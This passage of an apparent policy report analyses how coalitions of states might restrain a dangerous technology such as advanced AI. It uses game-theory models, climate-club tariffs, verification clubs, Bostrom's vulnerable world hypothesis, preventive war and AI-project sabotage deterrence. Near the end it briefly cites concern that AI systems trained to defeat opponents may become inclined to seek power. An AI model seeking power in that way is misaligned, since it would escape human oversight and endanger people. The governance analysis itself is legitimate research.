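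At less extreme levels of patience, an unequal agreement works nearly as well as the ideal one. Suppose countries value the next period 80% as much as this one and punish a defector only by going back to looking after themselves. The three least exposed countries would then refuse to pay an equal share. But if the least exposed paid 0.7% of its output and the most exposed paid 4.2%, all five would stay in and the risk would still be about 7.4%.

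The pessimistic result assumes that the catastrophe is permanent and that no amount of effort removes the danger. Heijnen and Dam note that folk theorems apply again if the catastrophe is reversible. They also apply, and more strongly, if universal restraint brings the risk to zero, as it does for the ten actors. A patient actor then compares an unlimited future with a limited one, and a modest yearly gain cannot make up for the difference. An actor that does not discount the future would turn down any rise in income that brought a 0.1% yearly risk where there had been none. If other sources already posed a 1% yearly risk, it would accept the extra 0.1% for any rise above 10%.

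Catastrophe as an end state is a serious obstacle in models with a 60% yearly risk but a minor one at 0.1%. At the lower risk, even if all ten actors defect, they have a 99% chance of surviving each year, far above the 39% or 87.5% weight needed for the threats to work.

### Punishing only the defector

A coalition would do better to hurt the defector without adding to the danger, such as by refusing to trade with it. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied such targeted penalties. Whoever imposes them still bears a burden, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishment is itself a public good, so members may leave it to others, a problem called second-order free riding.

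In the ten-actor example, if one defector stops, each of the others gains 1 unit a year, and a penalty must take more than 3.5 units from the defector to succeed. An actor that punishes alone comes out ahead only if each unit it spends takes more than 3.5 from the defector, or more than 8 if the risk is half as large. If all nine share the work, each unit spent needs to take only one unit from the defector, since each actor then spends about 0.4 and gains 1. But each would still prefer to leave the punishment to the other eight.

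Boyd and Richerson show that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable if actors punish defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, and those who fail to punish these shirkers, provided the penalties are large enough. The same mechanism can stabilise any rule, good or bad, which is why their title includes the words "or anything else". A group of states that shunned any member for refusing to race would be just as stable.

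Punishment is also hard to start, because the first punishers bear the whole burden and face the most defectors. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups of 18 in which each punisher makes a small sacrifice to signal that it is willing, and acts only if enough others have signalled too. Each punisher also loses less when more take part. In the paper's main case, a lone punisher would lose 1.5 times as much by punishing one defector as it does by cooperating, while six punishers would each lose about 4% as much as they do by cooperating.

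Punishers do better than free riders only in groups that have exactly enough of them, where each one is needed. Where there are more than enough, any one of them could stop punishing and avoid the burden. The population therefore settles at a mixture of punishers and others, and cooperation survives even though some members leave the punishing to others. When punishers are rare, they can spread only if group members are somewhat related, as in hunter-gatherer bands. If members are unrelated, punishers need a critical mass to start.

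States lack this relatedness, but they can deliberately arrange a critical mass. A treaty that takes effect only after a set number of countries ratify it serves the same purpose as the signals in the model, because no country has to punish before it knows that enough others will.

Letting people leave the group can also get punishment started, but this will not work against a shared risk. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) describes a model by Christoph Hauert and colleagues in which punishers can spread even when they are rare, because people may leave the group and support themselves. These loners give up the group's benefits and also escape its failures, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

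In 2010, Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared individual punishers with punishers who pay into a fund before anyone has defected. When everyone cooperates, members of a fund pay for enforcement they don't need. But a fund also exposes second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. If no one is defecting, an actor that would never punish looks just like one that would, while an actor that hasn't paid into the fund is easy to spot. Sigmund and colleagues found that individual punishers do better if second-order free riders go unpunished, and that funds do better if they are punished. A coalition could set up such a fund by charging every member a yearly enforcement fee and treating non-payment as a breach.

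### What people do when they can punish

Bowles and Gintis argue in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* that many people are inclined to punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. Their evidence includes two well-known sets of experiments.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of eight people draw on a shared resource that paid less as they used it more. Groups whose members could neither talk nor fine one another earned about 21% of the maximum possible. Groups that could impose fines but not talk earned about 37%, but only about 9% after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that could talk once and then chose their own system of fines earned about 93%, or 90% after those costs.

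Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) put students into groups of four and mixed the groups after every round, so that no one met the same person twice. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the group. In some rounds, students could then spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent took three from its target. In the last round without punishment, 59% contributed nothing. In the last round with it, 78% contributed at least 15 tokens. About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, even though they could not profit if that person contributed more later.

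That willingness is greater than self-interest would predict, and it would help a coalition whose members hesitated to bear the cost of sanctions. But anger at cheats is an individual feeling, and a cabinet or company board may weigh the cost of a sanction more coolly. The experiment also gave punishers the same resources as their targets, whereas a coalition may have to punish its strongest trading partner.

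Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in sixteen cities and found that in some of them people punished generous contributors nearly as much as free riders, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to about 18 in Boston. Boyd and colleagues add that when people punish without coordinating, punishers and their targets often lose more in total than the group gains from the extra cooperation.

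Among states, the equivalent would be a defector retaliating against the countries that sanctioned it. A coalition can reduce that danger by deciding on penalties together, so that no single member can be singled out for blame. Ostrom and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since fines did more harm than good until the groups could talk and choose their own rules.

### What Ostrom's villagers had and states lack

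Ostrom also studied real commons, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and in 1990 she described eight conditions shared by those that had lasted. Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource. The rules suit local circumstances, and the people bound by them can help change them. Users, or people answerable to them, watch for violations. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes easily, governments allow them to organise themselves, and large systems are built from smaller ones.

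States meet some of these conditions easily. They write their own treaties, so they can shape the rules, and no higher government forbids them to organise. They have courts and diplomatic channels for disputes, though these can be slow or expensive. Regional groups could form the lower layers of a larger system.

Graduated penalties suit a small yearly risk. If a defector adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the coalition could spend five years warning it and slowly raising penalties while adding only about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If the defector added 15% a year, the chance over the same five years would be 56%. Small penalties are also easier to agree on, and they allow for the possibility that an actor misunderstood the rules or broke them by mistake.

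Boundaries are harder for a coalition to enforce than for a village that can keep outsiders away from its fishing grounds. A coalition cannot shield its members from the risk an outsider creates. At best, it can know which actors are able to deploy the technology, and only while there are few of them. Monitoring is even harder if the technology fits in a hidden laboratory.

Villagers could also learn from their mistakes. When they overfished for a season, fewer fish were left, which gave them a reason to tighten the rules. A technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe usually gives no such warning beforehand, and afterwards it may be too late to change anything.

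Barrett also notes that the local users in Ostrom's cases manage their commons in places where a government could at least step in. At Alanya, national legislation had given the fishers' cooperative authority over such matters before it drew up its rules. The fishers did police themselves, but they had the backing of a state, and a coalition of states has no comparable authority above it.

Large firms are in between. If the law permits them to cooperate, firms in one country can sign a contract to abstain and ask a court to enforce it, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. But competition law might treat an agreement to withhold a profitable product as a cartel. Barrett notes that firms whose cooperation is illegal may be unable to negotiate openly, which would deprive them of the communication that helped Ostrom's groups most. Firms in different countries may have no common court,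 and then they face much the same problem as states.

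## The case for a club that excludes defectors

In Barrett's theory, members punish a defector by using the dangerous technology themselves, which raises the risk for everyone. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls such punishments internal, because they only change the payoffs within the original game. He favours external penalties, which hurt the defector in another area, usually trade. With trade penalties, a coalition can exclude defectors from its markets even though it cannot exclude them from the safety it creates.

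### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

D'Aspremont and colleagues devised a test for whether a cartel is stable. In a coalition of m members, let I(m) be what each member gets in a year and O(m) what each outsider gets. The coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving, which requires I(m) ≥ O(m − 1), and no outsider gains by joining, which requires O(m) ≥ I(m + 1). Economists usually apply the test to a two-stage game. Each actor first decides whether to join. Then the members do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

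In the ten-actor example, a coalition of fewer than five would lose by abstaining, so it gives up. The payoffs in the table are relative to the outcome in which all ten defect.

| Members | Each member's yearly gain | Each outsider's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the coalition gives up) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – |

As before, only a coalition of five is stable. A member of a larger one gains 3.5 by leaving, because the others stay in the coalition. The stable size depends only on the gain from defecting and the defector's own expected loss, so with a hundred actors the coalition would still have five members and the other ninety-five would defect.

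Barrett found in 1994 that stable coalitions tend to be small when cooperation would achieve a lot. When the gain from defecting is 1.5 units, the stable coalition has two members and secures 17 of a possible 85 units a year. When the gain is 4.5, a coalition of five secures 27.5 of a possible 55. At 9.5, all ten join, but cooperation can secure only 5 units a year.

The result has held up well. Finus, Furini and Rohrer gave a full analytical proof thirty years later in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*. In *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters*, the same economists let countries protect themselves against climate damage as well as cut emissions. Large coalitions then become possible, but they still achieve little, except under an assumption about adaptation that the economists consider unrealistic. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and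 Public Goods*, found that even binding agreements lead to full cooperation only in some cases, because players still choose which coalition to form.

Even the coalition of five is less secure than the test suggests, because the test compares payoffs only after everyone has adjusted. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk*, by Walker, Weikard and Richter, models countries that share a fishery, where heavier fishing makes a permanent collapse more likely. If one country's departure would lead countries to fish out the stock, a coalition of all the countries passes the test, however many there are. But when the payoffs include the fish that a departing country catches while the stock declines, full cooperation survives only between two countries, and only if they are patient and the stock grows slowly.

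In the coalition of five, a member that leaves gains 3.5 units a year until the other four give up, and loses 0.5 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, leaving is worthwhile if the others take more than about two years and nine months to give up.

### Paying the reluctant

The coalition could try to pay its members to abstain. If all ten actors abstain, they gain 55 units a year between them. But each could get 9 by leaving while the other nine stayed, and giving all ten that much would take 90 units. Barrett concludes more generally, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain.

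Payments work better if some actors are committed to staying. Suppose the original five will never leave and pay each of the other five slightly more than 3.5 units a year to abstain. The payers end up with almost 2 units each, up from 0.5, and the recipients with just over 9. Everyone is better off, but each of the ten would much rather receive payments than make them. An actor that never meant to use the technology would profit from building it and threatening to switch it on.

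Nordhaus leaves payments out of his club for a related reason. If three regions share a surplus of 300 units equally and a majority decides, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end.

Differences between actors can make payment easier. *The anti paradox of cooperation* argues that asymmetry can help cooperation in ordinary public-goods problems. Caparrós and Finus (2016) study weakest-link problems, in which the least careful participant determines everyone's safety. They find that unequal players fail to cooperate without payments, but the right payments can make even a coalition of all players stable.

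For example, if one of the ten actors valued its survival at 5,000 units instead of 1,000, it would lose an expected 5 units a year for each defector. It would be willing to pay the other nine about 3.5 units each to stop, even if it had to pay alone, because the total of about 31.5 is less than its expected loss of 45. At half the risk the scheme fails, because the lower risk reduces the worried actor's expected loss to 2.5 units per defector and raises the payment each defector would demand to more than 4.

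### What exclusion adds

Excluding a defector from trade costs the coalition less than bribing it, provided the threat works. Each member must threaten a larger penalty while the coalition is still growing than once it is complete, because fewer members impose it. Suppose every member that stops trading with an outsider costs the outsider 0.8 units a year and loses nothing itself. The five actors that would form a coalition anyway can then take 4 units from each outsider, more than the 3.5 it gains by staying out. Each actor that joins raises the penalty on those still outside, until all ten are in and anyone who left would lose 7.2 units. The former outsiders end up with 5.5 units each, up from the 5 they had when they could free-ride without penalty.

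If each member could take only 0.5 units, as in the earlier assurance game, the club would need eight members before a ninth wanted to join. Barrett notes that trade sanctions can create a similar game in treaties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which restricts trade with non-members, is the usual example.

Exclusion works better than most remedies when the yearly risk is small. At a yearly risk of 0.1% for each defector, the penalty must exceed 3.5 units, and at 0.05% it must exceed 4. A penalty of 4.5 units, which is what the technology is worth, is enough however small the risk. Losing customers can deter a defector that doesn't believe in the danger, but the members must believe in it to have a reason to exclude anyone.

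Nordhaus tested the idea on climate policy with a model of 15 regions. Members must charge at least a set price for carbon emissions and impose a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region considers only its own income. A coalition counts as stable if no region or group of regions would gain by switching sides.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Tariff needed |
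|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 2% brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | even 10% does not bring in every region |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins the club without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When he started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and no penalties, the coalition fell apart every time.

In his example, joining a club without tariffs would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year at $25 a ton, with the other rich countries already in. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Even after the $8.2 billion cost, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining than staying out.

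The club fails at $100 because joining costs a country more than it does at $25, while the tariff penalty for staying out is the same. A country that would charge itself $2.50 when the club requires $25 would charge itself $10 when the club requires $100. The gap it must close to join is then four times as wide, and closing it costs more than four times as much. A ban on a very profitable technology resembles the $100 club more than the $25 one.

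Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) lets outsiders retaliate with tariffs and still finds that a club can bring in every country. The club achieves between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on who starts it. Taxing imports for their carbon content, without making the tax a penalty for staying out, achieves only 3.4%. That difference supports Nordhaus's view that the main use of a tariff is to change other governments' policies. A coalition against a dangerous technology should likewise penalise all of a defector's trade, not only the goods made with the technology.

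### Sharing instead of punishing

A club can also attract members by giving them something that outsiders lack. A benefit of 4 units for members gives an actor the same incentive to join as a penalty of 4 units for outsiders. If an actor still stays out, though, the penalty makes that actor poorer, while the benefit makes the members richer.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, compare the two in a model of 12 regions facing a climate tipping point, an abrupt and lasting loss that becomes more likely as the world warms. Sharing technology raises members' earnings from production, and raises them more when the coalition is larger. Above a certain temperature, each further degree adds 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance of tipping, so this is one of the few treaty models with a yearly risk close to 0.1%. However, the loss is much smaller than the end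 of civilisation, at 4% of welfare in the main case.

The threat of a tipping point does not hold the coalition together. Before the tipping point arrives, coalitions are no larger than they would be without the threat. In one run with weak technology-sharing, nine regions begin as members and the group starts to break up in 2026. Every region joins when the tipping point arrives in 2050, but one leaves within four years and another in 2095. As the world warms, cooperation becomes more valuable, but free-riding on it becomes even more valuable, which is Barrett's paradox developing over time.

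Zhu and colleagues prove that sharing and sanctions of equal strength attract the same number of members when regions are identical. In their simulations of 12 unequal regions, sharing keeps all of them in the club longer than sanctions do and produces larger total benefits. The minimum sharing needed to keep every region in rises with temperature, except for a sharp drop when the tipping point is passed.

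The benefits a club shares must be useful, easy to withhold and safe. A substitute for the forbidden technology would be ideal, because it would also reduce the gain from defecting. Sharing advanced research or computing power might instead bring members closer to building the forbidden technology, and a member could learn what it needed and then leave. The club could close its markets to that member the next day, but it would struggle to take back the knowledge.

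### When the technology outgrows the penalty

A club would work more easily for climate policy than for a dangerous technology, because the technology might make a defector steadily less dependent on its trading partners, which burning coal does not do. The technology could replace imported goods and skills, and its profits could pay for whatever the defector still had to buy.

The most immediate problem is that a modest tariff is too small a penalty. The 4% tariff in Nordhaus's example would cost the United States about 0.1% of its 2011 output. If a technology made an actor 10% richer and added a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, exclusion would have to take about 4.5% of the actor's income to deter defection, assuming a discount rate of 2%. That is about 45 times the loss from the tariff, though an embargo might be enough.

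If the technology speeds up growth, even an embargo may fail. Suppose exclusion takes a share x of a defector's income for good, while the technology makes that income grow faster by a yearly rate a. With a discount rate d and an added yearly risk p, exclusion deters only if

x > (a − p)/d.

If defecting raises growth by 2 percentage points and carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the penalty must exceed 38% of income to deter an actor with a discount rate of 5%, and 95% to deter one with a discount rate of 2%. Even more patient actors cannot be deterred, because they will accept almost any loss now in return for permanently faster growth. Patience therefore weakens a coalition that relies on a fixed penalty, although it helps one that relies on reciprocity.

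The formula assumes that the growth advantage never ends, which is unlikely. Still, a defector that lost 10% of its income would make up the loss in a little over five years. The club would also have less to withhold over time. In the earlier example of defectors who start with 5% of the world's wealth, the coalition's share falls from 95% to half over 147 years, and trade outside it grows accordingly. Exclusion is therefore most useful at the start, before the defector has built up the technology, and a club that waits for proof of harm will probably act too late.

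### What exclusion costs the members

Unlike an embargo, a small tariff can benefit a large importer that imposes it, because it lowers the price that foreign sellers receive. Nordhaus relies on this effect to make members of his club want to carry out their threat. He contrasts it with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe too. Beyond a certain point, a higher tariff costs the importer more in lost trade than it gains on price. Members would therefore rather avoid any penalty large enough to have a chance of stopping a lucrative technology.

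How much members should be willing to lose by excluding a defector depends on how long it holds out. In the ten-actor example, each member gains 1 unit a year once a lone defector stops. At a discount rate of 5%, each member should accept losses of up to 3.6 units a year if the defector gives in after five years, 1.6 if it takes ten years and 0.6 if it takes twenty. If the defector adds a risk of only 0.05%, these figures halve. They also assume that all nine members help exclude the defector rather than leaving it to the others.

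The more useful the technology, the more the members give up by refusing products made with it. A government might accept more expensive imports, but it would find it harder to explain to its citizens why they could not buy a defector's cure for a disease. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

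Their legality is uncertain too. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club designed to comply with World Trade Organization rules. Members that restrict imports must also take measures at home, and they must admit goods from countries that reach the same goal by other rules. The paper acknowledges that this design raises unsettled legal questions but predicts that they would be resolved in the club's favor. A coalition could easily meet the first requirement, since its members have given up the technology themselves.

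### A club for verified AI

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a club of this kind for AI. They argue that countries competing for an advantage will skimp on checking whether their AI systems do what people intended. Export controls on computing hardware have bought time, but they call them "structurally transient" because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs. They want democracies to form a "supply chain coalition" that would admit to its markets only AI services that met verifiable safety standards. Suppliers would prove compliance with tamper-proof records of which model ran and what it did.

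The proposal addresses one weakness of the climate club, since automatic proof would make it easier to tell members from outsiders. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how large the coalition would have to be or what exclusion would cost a supplier, so they offer nothing comparable to Nordhaus's tariff results. Their club would also require less of its members than the coalition in this report does. They consider slowing automation futile, and their club would certify AI instead of forgoing it.

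Certification might not detect a small yearly risk, because records showing that a supplier ran an approved model cannot rule out a 0.1% yearly chance that the model causes a catastrophe. The club also cannot use market access to pressure a developer that sells nothing abroad, such as an army or a company that uses its best system only for its own research.

### One large defector

A club can succeed by ordinary standards and still fail to keep the risk of catastrophe low. If exclusion kept nine of the ten actors from defecting, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but the remaining defector could then expand its use of the technology and raise the risk again.

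Exclusion hurts a large defector less because its larger home market makes it less dependent on foreign trade. A large defector also gives other defectors somewhere to sell. Suppose again that a defector loses 0.5 units a year for each tenth of the world economy that shuts it out. If a defector with three tenths of the world economy is already outside, a small actor that followed it would lose only 3 units and gain 3.5, so it would leave. Each departure would reduce the penalty for the next actor to leave, and the club would collapse.

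The climate models support the same conclusion. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that a club started by the European Union and the United States can bring in every country at a carbon price of up to $53 a ton. If China is also a founder, the limit rises to $89.

Iverson (2024) describes a climate club with two tiers, in which outer members avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the inner members' carbon price. The stable inner tier consists of only the United States and the European Union, yet the arrangement achieves about a third of the ideal cut in emissions, four and a half times as much as countries would achieve without coordination. In a club for a dangerous technology, the outer tier might accept a cap on use. This would work only if limited use carried correspondingly little danger, and it would not suit a coalition that wants a complete ban. If five outer members each ran a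 fifth of the risk of a full defector, together they would add 0.1% a year, the same as one defector outside the club.

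## The case that only force or a central authority will do

Exclusion does little to a defector that is large, sells nothing abroad or grows fast enough to make up its losses. Some people conclude that a coalition facing such a defector must either stop it by force or create an authority that every actor has to obey.

### Why voluntary restraint might not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This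 condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Actors have the usual wide range of human motives. Many pursue money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

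Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. One involves weapons so easy to make that a few malicious people could destroy many cities, and another involves accidents that nobody foresaw. The other two are closer to the coalition's problem. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something that could devastate civilisation. For example, Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. In Type-2b, many actors each do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. The ten actors in the earlier example partly fit both types, because they are few and powerful but each adds only a little danger.

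Bostrom doubts that goodwill would solve a Type-2b problem. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a share of their income, but civilisation falls if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of them. Doubling people's altruism would then help only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

Self-interest also restrains actors much less when there are many of them. If a million actors with a discount rate of 2% could together add 1% to the yearly risk, then by the earlier income formula each would add its share for any rise in income above 0.00005%. With only ten actors, the rise would have to exceed 5%.

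Bostrom therefore argues that a general defence against black balls requires both preventive policing, which would let states stop dangerous individuals before they act, and global governance, which would make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. Governance matters more if only states and large companies can deploy the technology. Once global governance exists, he writes, "the solution becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid the dangerous use. A superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough.

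Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. He cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50%, which over 45 years implies a yearly risk of at least 1.5%. Other scholars think the risk was always very low. If the higher estimate is right, the superpowers failed to reach full agreement even though the danger was fifteen times as great as that from one defector. But disarming also meant giving up the protection that nuclear weapons gave each side against the other.

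Bostrom also warns that countries may not have time to negotiate once a vulnerability becomes obvious. This is less of a problem when the yearly risk is small. If one defector adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the cumulative chance would reach 95% in about 3,000 years. With ten such defectors, it would take about 300 years.

### Striking before the defector grows

Waiting does more harm if the technology is also making the defector stronger. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how the commitment problem mentioned earlier can lead a rational state to attack first when its rival will soon be stronger and cannot bind itself to keep a bargain.

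In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand each year over something that both it and a rival want. The rival either gives in or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. The rival values next year at a fraction δ of this year, and war would cost it c, measured in years' worth of everything in dispute. It attacks immediately if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

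Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 60%, δ is 0.95, and war would cost the rival five years' worth of what is in dispute. The left side is 0.27 and the right about 0.01, so the rival attacks. If it fights now, it can expect 9 years' worth after subtracting the cost of the war. If it waits, it can expect at most 3.9 years' worth, even if the rising state concedes everything this year, because from next year the rival will have to settle for 15% of what is in dispute each year.

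In this model, neither side hides anything, and both know that war is wasteful. The rival attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon notes that German leaders in 1914 had similar fears about Russia's growing power, though he doubts that these fears alone caused the war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains surprise attacks and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

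The formula depends on how suddenly power shifts. Suppose the defectors start with 5% of the world's wealth, grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the coalition, and have a chance of winning a war equal to their share of wealth. That chance never rises by more than 2% of its current value in a year, so a coalition with a discount rate of 2% or more has no reason to strike and does better by taking concessions while it can. A more patient coalition might attack. With a discount rate of 1%, it gains by striking at the start if the losses from war would be less than about 4.6 years' worth of what is in dispute.

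A technology that shifts power abruptly is more likely to provoke a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI that far surpasses people. It argues that if only one country developed such AI, it would probably gain a decisive advantage over all others. No treaty could then restrain that country, so its rivals might attack first even if its leaders sincerely intended to share the benefits. Possible remedies include reliable lie detection for leaders and AI that refuses to help its own country subjugate others.

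Fearon adds that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. A defector could do this by limiting its use of the technology. Sharing the technology instead might improve the balance of power, but it would increase the risk to everyone.

### When the war is more dangerous than the breach

A coalition that fears only the shared catastrophe has to compare the danger from the defector with the danger from a war. The table gives the highest chance the coalition should accept of the war itself causing an equally bad catastrophe, for example through nuclear weapons. It assumes a 2% discount rate, certain victory and no other losses from the war.

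| Yearly risk from the defector | War stops the defector for ten years | War stops the defector for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 15% | 58% | 88% |

The coalition should accept even a very dangerous war if the defector is running a 15% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, it should fight only when the chance of the war becoming catastrophic is below about one in twenty, or below one in a hundred if the defector could rebuild within ten years. Counting the deaths and destruction of an ordinary war would lower these limits further.

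President John F. Kennedy believed the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. A lone defector would take 400 to 700 years to add as much risk as one crisis that dangerous.

The defector can make the same comparison, so it may not believe a threat of war. Trying to convince it could also be dangerous. Fearon explains that words alone often fail because a bluffing state would say the same thing. A state that means its threat may have to mobilise troops or take other steps that create a risk of war. If the breach carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, a show of force with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe is as dangerous as ten years of the breach. The coalition can also always put off the decision, since waiting another year adds only 0.1% to the risk.

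But a threat doesn't have to be very believable to work. If a defector gains 3.5 units a year by defecting and would lose 350 in an attack, a yearly chance of attack just above 1% is enough to deter it. The coalition may also have other reasons to fight, such as fear of conquest. But that fear would be just as much a reason to attack a country that gained the same power from a perfectly safe technology. It would not give the coalition a reason to attack a defector whose dangerous technology brought only a modest economic gain.

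### Sabotage as a substitute for war

A coalition might avoid some of these dangers by disabling the defector's project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that the leading AI powers deter one another this way. They argue that a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would threaten them whether it kept control of its system or lost it. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not start. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists to some extent because a large AI project is hard to hide or protect.

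Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They believe "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want states to agree on what would provoke sabotage and how it might escalate. They also want states to be open enough for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an everyday AI service. They intend the standoff to buy time rather than last for decades.

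According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. A coalition of small countries might lack both abilities against a superpower.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the standoff to slow AI for a while at most. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually need less concentrated computing power, which will leave fewer obvious targets. Until then, states may protect their projects so well that only missiles could stop them. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system might then fire on the wrong site. Deterrence might also fail because it requires every important state to understand the threat in advance.

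Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states in such a standoff may train AI systems to defeat powerful opponents, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. But they remain unsure whether deterrence would do more harm than good, because racing is dangerous too and a delay would allow time to reduce the risks.

Sabotage is also harder to justify when the yearly risk is small. Suppose it delays a project by one year. If the project carries a 15% yearly risk of catastrophe, sabotage may be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of escalating into an equally catastrophic war. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of escalation must also be below 0.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with a much larger danger, because they think that letting AI systems improve their successors at full speed, without human control, would very probably end in disaster.

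### What deception adds and what it destroys

A coalition that does not want to fight can pretend that it would. In the example above, the defector only has to believe that the yearly chance of attack is slightly above 1%. A successful bluff would create that belief without the danger of a real attack.

But governments know that others bluff, so they may dismiss a genuine warning. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Such warnings were genuine, but Fearon finds that they had little effect on German leaders. A defector that catches the coalition bluffing once will have more reason to ignore the next warning.

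Hidden strength can cause a similar mistake. Before the war of 1904, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had only claimed to be strong, and if Japan had explained its plans, they would have been less likely to succeed. A coalition with a secret way to disable a defector's project would face the same dilemma, because the secret cannot deter a defector who doesn't know about it, but revealing it could help the defector prepare.

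Covert sabotage can avoid a public confrontation in which neither government wants to back down. However, Hendrycks and colleagues' plan requires states to know what will provoke an attack and to recognise the attack as a limited response. If a project fails for no apparent reason, its owner may not learn that it crossed a line, or may blame a rival for an accident.

Deception does the most damage to inspection. Inspectors learn where a project is and how it works, and a saboteur needs the same information. If members suspect that inspectors' reports will guide attacks, even honest members have a reason to keep inspectors out. The coalition would then find it harder to tell cheating members from frightened ones. Sabotage might delay one defector but leave the coalition unable to detect several others.

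Hendrycks and colleagues hope, by contrast, that the fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspection so they can prove their projects are harmless. For that to work, states must trust that projects passing inspection will be left alone. A coalition with a record of deceiving others would struggle to earn that trust.

### Who would restrain the authority?

A central authority could enforce a ban without bluffing or bargaining with each defector, but it might be impossible to remove. Bostrom illustrates how far preventive policing could go by imagining everyone in the world wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of danger. He acknowledges that such a system could help a despot suppress opposition or an intolerant majority impose its views. Even a system that a government built but rarely used would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later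 ruler could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve its use.

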